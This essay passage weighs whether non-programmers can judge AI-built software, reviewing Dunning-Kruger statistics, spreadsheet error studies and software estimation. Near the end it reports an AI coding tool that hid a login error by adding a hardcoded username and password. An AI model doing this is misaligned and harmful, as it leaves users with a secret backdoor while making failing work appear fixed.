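
The critics are right to distinguish checking from making. Checking the secretary's website properly is probably far easier than writing it would be, but he may still be unable to do it.

### Students who built applications without seeing the code

An experiment by Thorgeirsson and colleagues at ETH Zürich gives some reason to think that knowing about programming makes a difference to vibe coding, and that it may not be enough to describe software in plain language and judge it by its behaviour. They had 100 students from two universities in Zürich create small graphical applications by giving written instructions to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025.

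In each of three tasks, the students could try out a working sample application and had to reproduce it or add to it. One was a meal planner. Another had deliberately obscure labels, so that students had to describe its features rather than name a familiar kind of program. A grader who didn't know who had made each application scored its features on a four-point scale by how they behaved. Colours and layout did not have to match. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores averaged 0.45, and the best student scored 0.83.

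The researchers also tested the students' knowledge of computer science with 12 questions, their writing with an essay explaining a technical concept, and their general reasoning with 16 puzzles. Application scores had a correlation of 0.39 with computer science achievement and 0.29 with writing skill. Squaring these correlations shows that computer science alone accounts for about 15% of the differences between students' scores, and writing alone for about 8%. Together they account for 21%, so most of the variation had other causes. The 95% confidence interval for writing runs from 0.10 to 0.46, so it is not certain that computer science was the stronger predictor.

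Some of this could reflect general cognitive ability, since students who reason well may do well on everything. When the researchers controlled for the reasoning test, the correlation fell to 0.28 for computer science, which was still statistically significant, and to 0.19 for writing, which was not (p = 0.066). But the test was short and only moderately consistent, so controlling for it may have removed only part of the influence of general ability.

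The code was hidden, so the students with more computer science must have had some other advantage. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that these students may have been better at breaking a problem into parts, or may have known more precise words for what they wanted. The quality of the students' instructions correlated with their scores, at 0.48. This fits the idea that specifying a program draws on some of a programmer's knowledge, even in ordinary English.

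The experiment is weaker evidence about judging. A student could have scored low because they overlooked a fault, but also because the instructions were unclear or time ran out, as it did for several students who were close to a correct solution. The students also didn't have to work out unstated requirements, because the sample applications gave them a complete example of what they had to build, and a banner showed if there were features they hadn't yet tried. The secretary had no such example to compare his website with.

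Since the study is correlational, it can't show that a computer science course would make anyone better at vibe coding. Students who do well in computer science may also be more patient with computers, or more interested in them. Similarly, students who used language models more often tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.26). Heavy use may make people worse at expressing themselves, or people who find writing difficult may use the tools more, and the data can't separate these explanations. The secretary would not have qualified for the study, because every participant had completed an introductory computer science course and had used language models for programming before. The study therefore compares students who know some computer science with students who know more.

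## Whether the Dunning-Kruger effect is a statistical artefact

The evidence for the Dunning-Kruger effect comes from comparing people's scores with their own estimates of those scores, whereas the Zürich experiment compared what students knew with what they built. Critics have argued since 2002 that comparing scores with self-estimates can produce the effect by itself. If they are right, the 1999 graphs give no reason to think that the least skilled people are especially bad at noticing their own mistakes, and the argument about the secretary loses much of its psychological support.

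### How the graph can arise when everyone judges equally well

In Kruger and Dunning's graphs, students' average actual rank rises steeply from the weakest quarter to the strongest, while their average estimated rank is much flatter. Together, regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect are enough to produce this pattern.

Regression to the mean occurs whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated. People chosen for an extreme value on one will, on average, be less extreme on the other. The blog post *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't* (2010) gives the example of antidepressant trials, in which patients tend to improve whether they take the drug or a placebo. Some of this improvement is a placebo effect, but researchers also recruit people while they are depressed, and many of them would have been better a few months later anyway.

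The better-than-average effect is people's tendency to rate themselves above average. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) cites a survey in which 94% of college professors said their work was better than average.

Suppose that skill has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Self-ratings have the same spread and correlate with skill at 0.3, and everyone rates themselves 0.4 standard deviations too high on top of that:

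self-rating = 0.3 × skill + 0.4 + random error

The random error is the same size, on average, at every skill level, so in this sense nobody is a worse judge than anyone else. The lowest quarter has an average skill of −1.27. Multiplying this by 0.3 gives −0.38, and adding 0.4 gives +0.02, which is about the 51st percentile.

| Quarter, by skill | Average skill | As a percentile | Average self-rating | As a percentile |
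|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.27 | 10th | +0.02 | 51st |
| Second | −0.32 | 37th | +0.30 | 62nd |
| Third | +0.32 | 63rd | +0.50 | 69th |
| Highest | +1.27 | 90th | +0.78 | 78th |

The lowest quarter overestimates itself by 1.29 standard deviations, while the highest underestimates itself by only 0.49. Without the 0.4 added for the better-than-average effect, both would be off by 0.89. Regression therefore flattens the line of self-ratings and the better-than-average effect raises it, so the errors of the weakest look larger than those of the strongest.

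The correlation of 0.3 is a little low but not unrealistic. In their study of shape puzzles, McIntosh and colleagues found that people's actual performance correlated at 0.43 with their estimates of their rank and at 0.47 with their estimates of their score. The example doesn't exactly match the 1999 data, in which the weakest students placed themselves between the 55th and 68th percentiles.

Regression also works in the other direction. If we sort the same imaginary people by self-rating, the most confident quarter averages about the 65th percentile in skill and the least confident quarter about the 35th. If the secretary's self-knowledge is like theirs, the committee would learn rather little by asking him how good he is at judging websites.

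### Luck on the test

Some of the regression comes from chance variation in test scores. Suppose a student who can usually answer 12 of 20 grammar questions has a bad day and gets 9, but guesses that she got 12. Her low score puts her in the weakest group and makes her guess look 3 points too high. *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a 2022 article by Robert McIntosh and Sergio Della Sala, calls this "double dipping", because researchers use the same score to rank people and to measure their errors.

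Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, made the original statistical objection. (Joachim Krueger is not the Justin Kruger of the 1999 paper.) Krueger and Mueller repeated the experiment and tested several variables that might explain why low scorers overestimate themselves, but found no evidence for any. Regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect together predicted the lopsided errors, and removing either one eliminated the lopsidedness. According to Ehrlinger and colleagues' summary, correcting for the tests' unreliability also removed much of the misjudgement in two datasets.

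Ehrlinger's team, which included Kruger and Dunning, applied the same kind of correction to data from everyday tasks. They asked undergraduates to estimate their course exam results and college debaters to judge how they had done in tournaments. Poor performers still greatly overestimated themselves after the correction.

A cleaner remedy is to measure skill separately. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022), a reply to McIntosh and Della Sala, Dunning cites a 2017 study in which Feld, Sauermann and de Grip asked economics students to estimate their performance in an exam, but grouped them by their grades in previous courses. The effect shrank somewhat but remained. McIntosh and colleagues likewise used 48 puzzles to measure skill and 90 others to measure errors of self-estimation. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more; the correlation between skill and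 overestimation was −0.57 for ranks and −0.43 for scores.

So luck on the test doesn't explain the whole effect, but this is not enough to establish the dual burden, because people's estimates of their own skill are noisy too. The worked example assumes that everyone's skill is known exactly, which rules out luck on the test, and the familiar graph still appears. Ehrlinger's correction and Feld's grouping deal with errors in measuring skill, but not with the noise in self-estimates.

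McIntosh and colleagues therefore examined how much of the link between skill and overestimation came from people's actual scores and how much came from their ability to judge their answers. When people estimated their rank, the total link was −0.54. Scores contributed −0.69, and the measures of metacognition contributed +0.15, which slightly weakened the effect. They concluded that we can learn almost nothing about metacognition from the classic graph. However, the large contribution from scores is partly built in, because overestimation is the estimate minus the score. The analysis is good evidence against the dual burden as an explanation of the graph, but it does not explain why people's estimates are so vague.

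### Hard tasks can reverse the picture

If the graph depends on a general tendency to rate oneself too high, it should change when that tendency changes. Replacing +0.4 with −0.4 in the example puts the lowest quarter's average self-rating at the 22nd percentile and the highest quarter's at the 49th. The weakest people now look fairly accurate and the strongest look badly mistaken, although everyone has as much insight as before.

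Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found something very similar in *Skilled or unskilled, but still unaware of it*. According to Ehrlinger and colleagues, they ran three studies with trivia questions, a word game and similar tasks designed to seem easy or difficult. People's estimates of their rank depended heavily on how difficult the task seemed and had little to do with how well they did. After an easy task, people generally thought they had done well compared with others, so the weakest performers were grossly overconfident. After a difficult one, people generally thought they had done badly, so the best performers misjudged their rank the most.

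Moore and Healy observed that people overestimate their own scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) suggests that the Dunning-Kruger effect may follow from it, because the same test can be hard for a weak student and easy for a strong one. On this view, the weak student overestimates her score for the same reason that the strong student would on a harder test.

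Ehrlinger and colleagues replied that Burson's team had chosen unfamiliar tasks at the extremes of difficulty. They pointed out that the 1999 tests weren't easy. In the studies they cite, average scores ranged from 49% to 66%, yet the weakest students still ranked themselves far too high. This is a fair objection to the idea that only easy tasks produce the effect. But McIntosh and colleagues later found that, among the same people doing the same puzzles, whether the weakest or the strongest made the larger errors depended on what they were estimating. When participants estimated their rank out of 100, their average estimate was 58, though the true average must be about 50, and the weakest made the larger errors. When they estimated their performance on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (a perfect score), their average estimate was 62, though the true average was 77.5, and the strongest made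 the larger errors.

Ehrlinger's team also tested whether poor performers know they did badly but prefer not to admit it. In three studies they offered incentives for accurate estimates, and the overestimation persisted. That counts against face-saving, but it doesn't rule out a statistical artefact, because money can't make someone's vague idea of their score more precise. The team's analysis of earlier data supports their position more directly. Poor performers misjudged their rank mainly because they were wrong about their own scores, and less because they were wrong about other people's.

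### Random numbers and the ends of the scale

Nuhfer and colleagues took the statistical criticism further in two papers, from 2016 and 2017, that used simulations with random numbers. If a computer gives each imaginary person a random percentile for skill and an unrelated random percentile for self-rating, each quarter of the skill ranking rates itself at about the 50th percentile on average. The lowest quarter, whose average skill percentile is 12.5, therefore appears to overestimate itself by 37.5 points, and the highest appears to underestimate itself by the same amount.

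The blog Economics from the Top Down (2022) concludes from this kind of argument that the effect has nothing to do with human psychology. It calls the effect "autocorrelation", a variable correlated with itself. The test score is used as the measure of skill, and it is also subtracted from the self-rating to measure overestimation. If scores and self-ratings are unrelated and equally spread, this alone gives a correlation of −0.71 between skill and overestimation.

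The blog's conclusion goes too far. If people knew their scores, the two lines on the graph would coincide, however often the calculation used the score. Random self-ratings would mean that people had no idea how they had done, which would be a remarkable psychological finding. The simulations support only the narrower conclusion that the graph alone can't show that weak performers have *less* insight than strong ones.

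*A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) offers an explanation based on the limits of possible scores. Nobody can underestimate a score of zero or overestimate a perfect one. In Kruger and Dunning's card puzzles, the weakest quarter averaged 0.3 out of 10, so almost any error in their guesses had to be an overestimate.

Nuhfer's group also studied real students. Eric Gaze, a co-author, wrote in Scientific American that nearly 80% of unskilled students were fairly good at estimating their ability and 3.9% significantly underestimated it. That leaves about one in six who significantly overestimated their ability. Dunning objects that the group sorted people into crude categories, such as more or less than 20 points overconfident. With a cut-off like that, a student whose estimate was 19 points too high would count as fairly accurate. The share of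 students who count as "unskilled and unaware" depends on the cut-off, so neither side can settle much with this percentage.

### Looking for worse judgement among low scorers

If low scorers really have less insight into their own ability, the data should contain signs of this that regression to the mean doesn't produce. Gignac and Zajenkowski looked for two such signs in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020). They fitted a straight line to the measured and self-rated intelligence of 929 people. If low scorers judge themselves less accurately, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the line than those of high scorers, and the relationship between measured and self-rated intelligence should be curved.

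In the Glejser test, people's distance from the line had a correlation of −0.05 with their measured intelligence, so the scatter was about the same at every level of intelligence. A curve fitted the data no better than a straight line.

Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that the way Gignac and Zajenkowski converted participants' answers to IQ scores may have produced this result. Participants had marked one of 25 boxes, from low to high intelligence, and the boxes were converted to IQs from 40 to 160 in steps of 5. A mark in box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about one person in a hundred exceeds. Hiller thinks someone who marks box 20 more likely means they are at about the 80th percentile, an IQ of roughly 112. Similarly, box 10 became 85, although the person probably meant something like 96. The conversion would therefore hide overestimation among people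 with low scores and exaggerate errors among people with high scores.

Hiller admits assuming that people think of the boxes as something like percentiles, and recommends rerunning the tests with converted answers but hasn't done so. The objection considerably weakens the 2020 result but doesn't reverse it. Hiller also notes that Gignac later questioned whether the Glejser test is valid for this purpose.

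The best evidence on the other side comes from Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*. They modelled a test-taker as someone who starts with a belief about their own ability and adjusts it in light of how the test seemed to go. People don't know for certain which of their answers were right, so the model includes a probability *ε* of being mistaken about any one answer. In its simplest form, if *p* is the chance of answering correctly, the chance of *believing* that one answered correctly is:

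(1 − *ε*) × *p* + *ε* × (1 − *p*)

The number of answers a person believes they got right is the sum of the right answers they recognise as right and the wrong answers they take to be right. If the probability of misjudging an answer, *ε*, is 0.4, someone who gets 5 of 20 questions right will believe on average that they got 9 right, and someone who gets 18 right will believe they got between 11 and 12. The weak student overestimates and the strong one underestimates, although both are equally likely to misjudge any given answer. Their prior beliefs about their ability would pull the estimates even closer together.

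Jansen and colleagues compared a version of the model in which *ε* is the same for everyone with one in which it falls as scores rise, as the dual burden predicts. The two versions differ most at very high and very low scores, which few people get, and they are hard to tell apart on a graph with only four points. The researchers therefore repeated the 1999 grammar and logic studies online, with 3,515 and 3,543 people in the final analyses.

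The dual-burden version fitted better for both grammar and logic. The best-fitting *ε* fell from 0.45 for a score of zero to 0.35 for a perfect score in grammar, and from 0.5 to 0.35 in logic. The improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was small. The squared errors of the model's predictions fell by about 1.0% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. In the grammar example above, the student with 5 right answers would now believe that 9.25 were right instead of 9, so by this rough calculation, being a worse judge than other people adds a quarter of a question to an overestimate of about four.

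The values of *ε* are also hard to take literally, because they imply that someone with a perfect grammar score would wrongly doubt seven of their twenty answers. Jansen and colleagues say that their conclusions apply more broadly to how far people revise their beliefs in light of their performance, rather than to one particular parameter.

Jansen's and McIntosh's teams disagree less than it seems. Both found that poor performers are somewhat worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and that this explains at most a small part of the Dunning-Kruger graph. They differ on whether it explains any of it. The two studies used different tasks, and McIntosh's participants rated each answer, whereas Jansen's only estimated their total score.

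Both sides accept an exception for people who confidently follow a wrong rule, as some students did with the card puzzles. Dunning gives the example of £100 invested at 5% compound interest for 20 years, which grows to £265. People who think that money grows in a straight line answer £200 and are quite sure, while people without a theory are more aware that they don't know. McIntosh and colleagues allow that low skill and high confidence can go together in such cases. For the secretary, a comparable mistake might be to think that a page is private because nothing on the site links to it.

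### Counting accepted faults

The effect's interpretation and measurement remain debated, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's judgement of their own work. The problem also affects studies of AI systems. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) defines a code model's overconfidence as its perceived performance minus its actual performance, then tests whether overconfidence is higher where actual performance is low. If all the models reported the same confidence, this method would show the effect automatically.

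Dunning points out that the pattern of misjudgement is real whatever causes it, and that only the cause is disputed. A weak student who expects a B− and gets a D+ has a problem either way. But the cause matters for deciding who should check software. If vague self-estimates are the whole explanation, a skilled programmer's opinion of their own judgement is no more trustworthy than the secretary's, even though the programmer may find many more faults.

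Some evidence comes from counting people who failed without realising it, rather than from comparing self-ratings with scores on a scale. Dunning cites a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, of whom 36 failed. Only 3 of the 36 realised they had failed before watching a video of themselves, and only 17 did afterwards. This doesn't establish that the weaker students had less insight, because Dunning doesn't say how many of the 59 who passed thought they had failed. If nearly everyone expected to pass, the students who failed would have been wrong even if they had no less insight than the others.

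For code, researchers can avoid self-ratings by giving people programs known to be faulty and counting how many they accept at each level of skill. Regression in self-ratings cannot distort this count. Researchers need to measure skill separately from the judgements they are counting, or luck could again affect both. They also need to include some sound programs, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would look like a good judge.

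## Overconfidence in technical work before AI coding tools

Researchers were counting errors in people's spreadsheets long before AI tools could write code. A spreadsheet is a program because its formulas tell the computer what to calculate. The person who writes them is often an accountant or a manager who never studied programming. In a typical experiment, people build a spreadsheet for a problem, then estimate how likely it is that they made a mistake. The researchers already know the answer to the problem, so they can tell which spreadsheets are wrong.

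### Spreadsheet builders

In 1987, Brown and Gould had nine highly experienced spreadsheet users build three spreadsheets each from written problems. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) reports that 63% of the 27 spreadsheets contained errors (other accounts of the experiment give 44%) and that all nine users made at least one. On average, the users said they were "quite confident" that their spreadsheets were accurate.

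"Quite confident" was the fourth point on a five-point scale, so it may have meant only moderate confidence. Panko, of the University of Hawaii, therefore asked for a probability. He had 80 information systems students prepare a two-year income statement from a short description of a company that sells slow cookers to restaurants. All had taken one course that taught spreadsheets and another that used them extensively. Thirty-five worked alone and the rest in groups of three.

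The calculation isn't advanced, but it is easy to get wrong. For example, the description gives the factory rent as $3,000 per month, while the statement covers whole years. A student who enters $3,000 instead of $36,000 gets a first-year profit after tax of $129,000, which looks plausible, but the right answer is $104,250.

Students who worked alone put their chance of having made an error at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. Groups of three estimated 13%, and 27% had made an error, so they were better calibrated mainly because they made fewer errors. When Panko showed one class the results and asked the students who had worked alone to raise their hands if they thought they had got it right, well over half did.

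This is overestimation, and it's harder to explain away than the Dunning-Kruger graph. Panko compared the average guess of all the students with their actual error rate, without first sorting them by score, so regression to the mean can't have produced the gap. But we can't tell from these averages whether the students with faulty spreadsheets were any more doubtful than the others.

Part of the problem may be arithmetic. If each formula has a probability *e* of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that a spreadsheet with *N* formulas contains at least one error is:

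1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

In a second experiment, Panko's students thought they had a 12.5% chance of getting any one cell wrong. For a task whose model solution had 42 cells, that implies a 99.6% chance of at least one error, far higher than the students' estimates for the whole spreadsheet. Their figure for a single cell was probably too high, but even a much lower one would make an error somewhere likely. *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, a later version of Panko's paper, summarises audits of 88 spreadsheets in real use. Auditors found errors in 94% of them, and on average 5.2% of the formula cells were wrong. At that rate, a spreadsheet with 42 formulas would have an 89% chance of containing an error.

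### What warnings and experience changed

Panko's second experiment tested whether a warning would reduce overconfidence. Fifty-five students each built two spreadsheets, a harder version of the income statement and a bid for building a wall. He told 28 of them that 80% of earlier students had made errors on the first task and 40% on the second. Before starting, the warned students put their own chance of an error at 56% on average, and the others at 37%. Both groups were more confident after finishing, with average estimates of 43% and 31%, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. Panko's explanation is that people catch some of their mistakes while building and conclude that they are good at catching them.

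The warning may also have improved the spreadsheets. Seven of the 28 warned students got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the 27 others. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in thirteen on the usual two-sided test, so the result is promising but not conclusive. Three quarters of the warned students still handed in at least one wrong spreadsheet.

The students in this experiment still overestimated their own performance, but they expected other people to make fewer errors than they would, whereas those in the first experiment had expected others to make more. Moore and Healy describe this combination of overestimation and underplacement for difficult tasks.

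In two spreadsheet studies, experience did little to help people avoid or find errors. Panko cites a 1998 study of the wall task in which undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience at work, and business students with a lot of it had almost identical error rates. In a 1993 study, people searched existing spreadsheets for errors. Those with more than 250 hours of experience building spreadsheets at work finished faster than those with little or none, but found no more errors. Neither result concerns confidence directly, but if experience makes people more confident without reducing their errors, it makes them more overconfident.

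Systematic testing seems a better remedy. *Exploring Human Factors in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) describes an experiment by Burnett in which people applied a testing method to their spreadsheets and corrected 92–96% of the errors they found. This is encouraging, but the figure excludes errors they didn't find. Many people never test their spreadsheets this way. In a small survey reported in Discover's *Spreadsheet Risks in Science*, 71% of researchers who use spreadsheets had taught themselves, and only 20% had colleagues check their work for errors.

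People also judge spreadsheets by how they look. In a 1996 experiment that Panko describes, Reithel and colleagues showed people short and long spreadsheets, some well formatted and some poorly formatted. People trusted the long, well-formatted ones most, even though a longer spreadsheet has more places for errors.

### Engineers ranking themselves

Trained engineers also rate themselves very highly, so a lack of training may not fully explain this overconfidence. Zenger (1992), in *Why Do Employers Only Reward Extreme Performance?*, surveyed engineers at two firms, and more than a third placed themselves in the top 5%. If the respondents were typical of their firms, at most about one in seven of those who did so could have been right.

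This is overplacement. A total of this kind proves that many people are wrong but not which ones, so it can't settle whether the better engineers placed themselves more accurately. The engineers may also have judged themselves by different standards. If one values speed and another values code that never breaks, each could be near the top by their own measure.

Employers may encourage overconfidence. Econlib, an economics website, reports that managers at two companies with about 7,600 employees in total gave around 95% of them ratings such as "good", "superior" or "outstanding". An engineer who has only heard that their work is good has little reason to suspect that it's average. The same page cites a survey of clerical and technical workers in which 58% put themselves in the top 10%.

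### Estimates of working time

Magne Jørgensen and his colleagues in Norway have studied how well software developers predict the hours a task will take. Researchers can check these predictions against the actual hours, whereas an engineer's rank is partly a matter of opinion. Developers often give a range, such as "between 100 and 200 hours", and say how sure they are, so researchers can also test for overprecision, or excessive certainty.

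The results below come from *Better Sure than Safe?* by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, and from the summary of earlier studies in *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates* by Jørgensen and Moløkken.

| Who gave the ranges | Stated certainty | Ranges that held the actual hours |
|---|---|---|
| Students, for small programming tasks | 98% | about 60% |
| Students, for 195 parts of 13 team projects | 90% | 62% |
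| 12 professionals, for the first 10 of 30 maintenance tasks | 90% | 64% |
| Professionals, for 49 parts of 3 industrial projects | "almost certain" | 35% |
| 20 professionals, for one whole project | 90% | 10% |

In the last of these studies, staff of an e-commerce software company read the specification of a project that had taken about 2,400 hours. All 20 guessed too low, and the median guess of the five software developers was 660 hours. None of the developers or project managers gave a range that reached 2,400 hours. Only two people did, both engagement managers, who deal with contracts and customers. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the technical staff broke the project into parts and left some out, while the others thought about the project as a whole.

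A single project is weak evidence, because if it ran unusually long, everyone's estimates would be wrong for the same reason, although its leader remembered no exceptional problems. The guesses were also far too low, so the ranges failed because they were set too low as well as too narrow. But the industrial projects in the table and the students' results show a similar pattern. Professionals did worse than students in both cases, though the tasks were different and the students had learned about overconfidence in their course.

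People may not attach much meaning to the percentages. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 students to give a range for the same programming task, telling some to be 50% sure and others 75%, 90% or 99% sure. If the uncertainty followed a normal distribution, the 99% ranges should have been nearly four times as wide as the 50% ones, but all four groups gave ranges of about the same width relative to their estimates. Each student saw only one percentage, though, and most would probably give a wider range for 99% than for 50% if asked for both.

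Developers also have reasons to sound surer than they are. One told the researchers that very wide ranges would look like "a total lack of competence". This developer may have been right. In another of the studies, 37 software professionals with some management experience compared two imaginary developers who both claimed to be 90% sure. One gave narrow ranges, and three out of five contained the actual hours. The other gave wide ranges, and four out of five did. Thirty-five of the professionals preferred the developer with the narrow ranges, and 29 thought that this developer knew more about the tasks. So some of the overconfidence in the table may be in what people say rather than what they believe.

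### Knowing which test worked

Programmers also have to choose how to look for faults, and it helps to know which methods work for them. In *On (Mis)perceptions of testing effectiveness*, Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2020) tested whether final-year computing students in Madrid knew this about themselves. The students could program well but had little or no professional experience and no training in testing. They spent three weeks learning three techniques, then used each on a different program of just over 200 lines that the researchers had seeded with seven faults.

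The first technique was reading the code. The second was branch testing, which means choosing inputs so that every condition in the code is true in some tests and false in others. The third was equivalence partitioning, which means sorting inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, such as children and adults on the ticket page, and testing each group.

Afterwards, 23 students said which technique had helped them find the most defects, and 11 were wrong. On average, the share of faults these 11 found with the technique they named was 31 percentage points lower than with their best one, a gap of about two faults out of seven. A year later, 19 out of 37 students were wrong, with an average gap of 25 points. Students in both years did a little better than if they had picked one of the three techniques at random, which would be wrong about two times in three, but there were too few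 students to rule out guessing.

This error doesn't fit any of the three forms of overconfidence, because the students were comparing their own results across techniques and could get the comparison wrong while being modest about how many faults they had found. Vegas and colleagues didn't compare stronger students with weaker ones, so the study doesn't show whether skill helps. The technique students thought had worked best was often the one they thought they had applied best, so they may have relied on that impression when judging effectiveness. In the second year, 26 of 38 students named equivalence partitioning as both their favourite technique and the easiest, but it had been the most effective for only 9 of those 26.

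### Students predicting their scores

*Do computer science students know what they know?* (Murphy and Tenenberg, 2005) investigated how well students could judge their own knowledge, using a quiz on data structures, the ways programs organise information, such as lists and trees. A companion article, *Knowing What I Know*, explains that the students were taking courses for which data structures were a prerequisite, and that the researchers compared the students' estimates of their performance with their actual performance.

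This design measures how much students overestimate or underestimate what they remember. That differs from judging a program, since a student might predict their quiz score exactly and still miss a fault in a colleague's code. Regression to the mean would also complicate any comparison of weak and strong students. Duran, Rybicki and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Value of Student Self-Evaluation in Introductory Programming*, concluded that the self-evaluation instrument they studied, and others like it, need to be greatly improved. Until they are, it would be premature to say whether better programming students also judge themselves better.

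### Why practice often fails to correct confidence

A common explanation for these results is that people rarely find out how wrong they were. Jørgensen and colleagues looked at more than 100 industrial projects, about 30% of which had estimated individual activities as ranges. Only three had recorded the actual hours in a form that could be compared with the estimates. Spreadsheet builders who don't test their work also rarely discover their errors, and they finish sooner, which rewards them for not testing.

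Panko uses research on experts to argue that experience improves calibration only when people get regular, detailed feedback and analyse it. Expert bridge players, who go over each hand, are well calibrated. Blackjack dealers see just as many cards but don't need to think about the outcome, and they are no better calibrated about blackjack than anyone else. Jørgensen and colleagues say that weather forecasters and people who bet on horses are also well calibrated.

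In software, the evidence on feedback is mixed. The 12 professionals in the table learned the actual hours after each task. The share of their ranges that included that number rose from 64% in the first ten tasks to 70% in the next ten and 81% in the last ten, a clear improvement but still short of 90%.

In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen hired ten experienced consultants to make the same five changes to a web system. Each consultant knew how long one change had taken before estimating the next. For the first three changes, the consultants were 56% sure on average that they would finish within 10% of their estimate, but they did so 7% of the time. For the last two, they were 62% sure and did so 35% of the time. The gap narrowed because their estimates improved, probably as they got to know the system, and not because they became less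 confident.

A parallel study with five student developers suggests how people can ignore feedback. The students tended to count a near miss as a success and to dismiss a very large overrun as an exception. The three who showed signs of learning had mostly followed an explicit rule, such as adjusting their confidence to how often they had been right so far, while the other two relied mainly on intuition.

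Skill may have helped some of the consultants. The two fastest took about 12 and 16 hours to do work that took the slowest 45, and they were fairly well calibrated except on the widest range. This is only weak evidence, because each consultant did five tasks and a single miss changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Gruschke and Jørgensen think these two may just have run into fewer surprises. They also cite earlier work in which teams were more overconfident if a member claimed very high knowledge.

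Remembering past mistakes does not cure overconfidence either. Jørgensen and Moløkken had 19 teams from a Norwegian company estimate the same web project, and first asked nine of them to recall how far similar projects had missed their estimates. On average, these nine teams recalled that about a third of such projects had exceeded their estimates by more than 50%. Yet their maximum averaged 146% of their best estimate, compared with 150% for the other teams. Their minimum was higher, at 88% compared with 71%, because they remembered hardly any projects that had taken much less time than planned. The reminder therefore made their ranges narrower.

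Feedback on faults is also limited because people usually learn about the faults they found and not the ones they missed. In the first year of the Madrid study, the students ran test cases that the researchers had prepared. In the second year they ran their own and could see the results, but about half of them still named the wrong technique. They could not tell how many faults were left. The secretary is in the same position whenever he spots something wrong with his website and the tool corrects it. If Panko is right about his students, each correction will make the secretary more confident, however many faults remain.

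## What a user sees of a program and what stays hidden

After twenty tries, the secretary has a website that loads, accepts new members and looks the way he asked. The tool has described what it built in a few clear paragraphs, and no error message has appeared. Each of these is some evidence that the site works, but people tend to read more into it than it supports, for reasons that often have little to do with programming skill.

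### Running the program and looking at the result

Getting a program to run means avoiding or fixing many mistakes. People who write code by hand see most of these mistakes as they make them, but an AI tool may handle them out of the user's sight. Jha and colleagues sort coding tools into levels by what the human still has to approve. With the simplest tools, a programmer accepts or rejects each suggested line. An autonomous agent plans, writes and tests a program without asking permission at each step, so the person approves only the final result.

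This gives the secretary a better first version, but it also changes which faults remain. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* describes an application whose code called an encryption function that doesn't exist. The call failed, but the surrounding code caught the error, and the application kept storing its secrets without effective encryption. Many invented functions break something visible, so someone corrects them during development. Those that survive are silent defects, faults that don't show in ordinary use or in the checks that people ran. If the secretary and the tool repair everything that looks wrong, only silent defects can remain.

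A repair can even create a hidden security flaw. In another of the applications, logging in produced an error, and the tool avoided it by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed user name and password written into the code. The user no longer saw the error, but anyone who found the password could now log in.

People also judge a program by its results when they can see the code. In *GridBook*, Srinivasa Ragavan, Hou and colleagues tested a spreadsheet system that let 20 data analysts type a question in ordinary English into a cell. The system turned the question into a formula and displayed both alongside the result. The analysts relied heavily on "eyeballing" the result, and usually did not read the formula or test it rigorously. They also said the generated formulas were hard to understand, even when they knew the formula language.

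Eyeballing does catch some errors. Suppose the secretary keeps a spreadsheet of 400 members who have each paid £30, and asks for the total. If the answer is £120, he will know that something is wrong. If the formula leaves out the last 21 rows, the answer is £11,370 instead of £12,000, and he may well accept it. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) says that checking whether a spreadsheet looks reasonable is a good way to begin testing, but finds no evidence that this substantially lowers error rates or catches the most serious errors.

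People who program for their own purposes also have less reason to look further. According to research summarised in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), they care mainly about the goal rather than the software, and they tend to discover their requirements as they go along. The secretary, for example, has what he wanted once the membership form works.

### Text that reads smoothly

Psychologists call how easily the mind takes something in "processing fluency". People partly rely on this ease when they judge whether something is true. In an experiment published in 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance.

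Trusting a statement because it is easy to read is often reasonable, since familiar statements are easier to read and people have probably met more true statements than false ones. The habit misleads people when the ease comes from something other than familiarity. A language model can describe a faulty program as fluently as a correct one, whereas a human programmer who was unsure of the work might hesitate or write muddled notes.

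Much the same applies to the look of the website. When people made websites by hand, a polished page took hours, so it was a rough sign that the maker had been careful in general. An AI tool can produce a polished page in minutes, so polish is now much weaker evidence of care.

It's hard to say how much fluency contributes to the secretary's satisfaction. The people in the experiment had almost nothing else to judge by, while he can try his site out. Fluency probably matters most for claims he can't easily check, such as the tool's statement that it stores members' details securely.

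### Knowing how to use something and knowing how it works

Once the secretary has used the site for an evening, he may also feel that he understands it. That may be the illusion of explanatory depth, which Spinellis warned about in code reviewers. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure of their experiments:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
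2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener.
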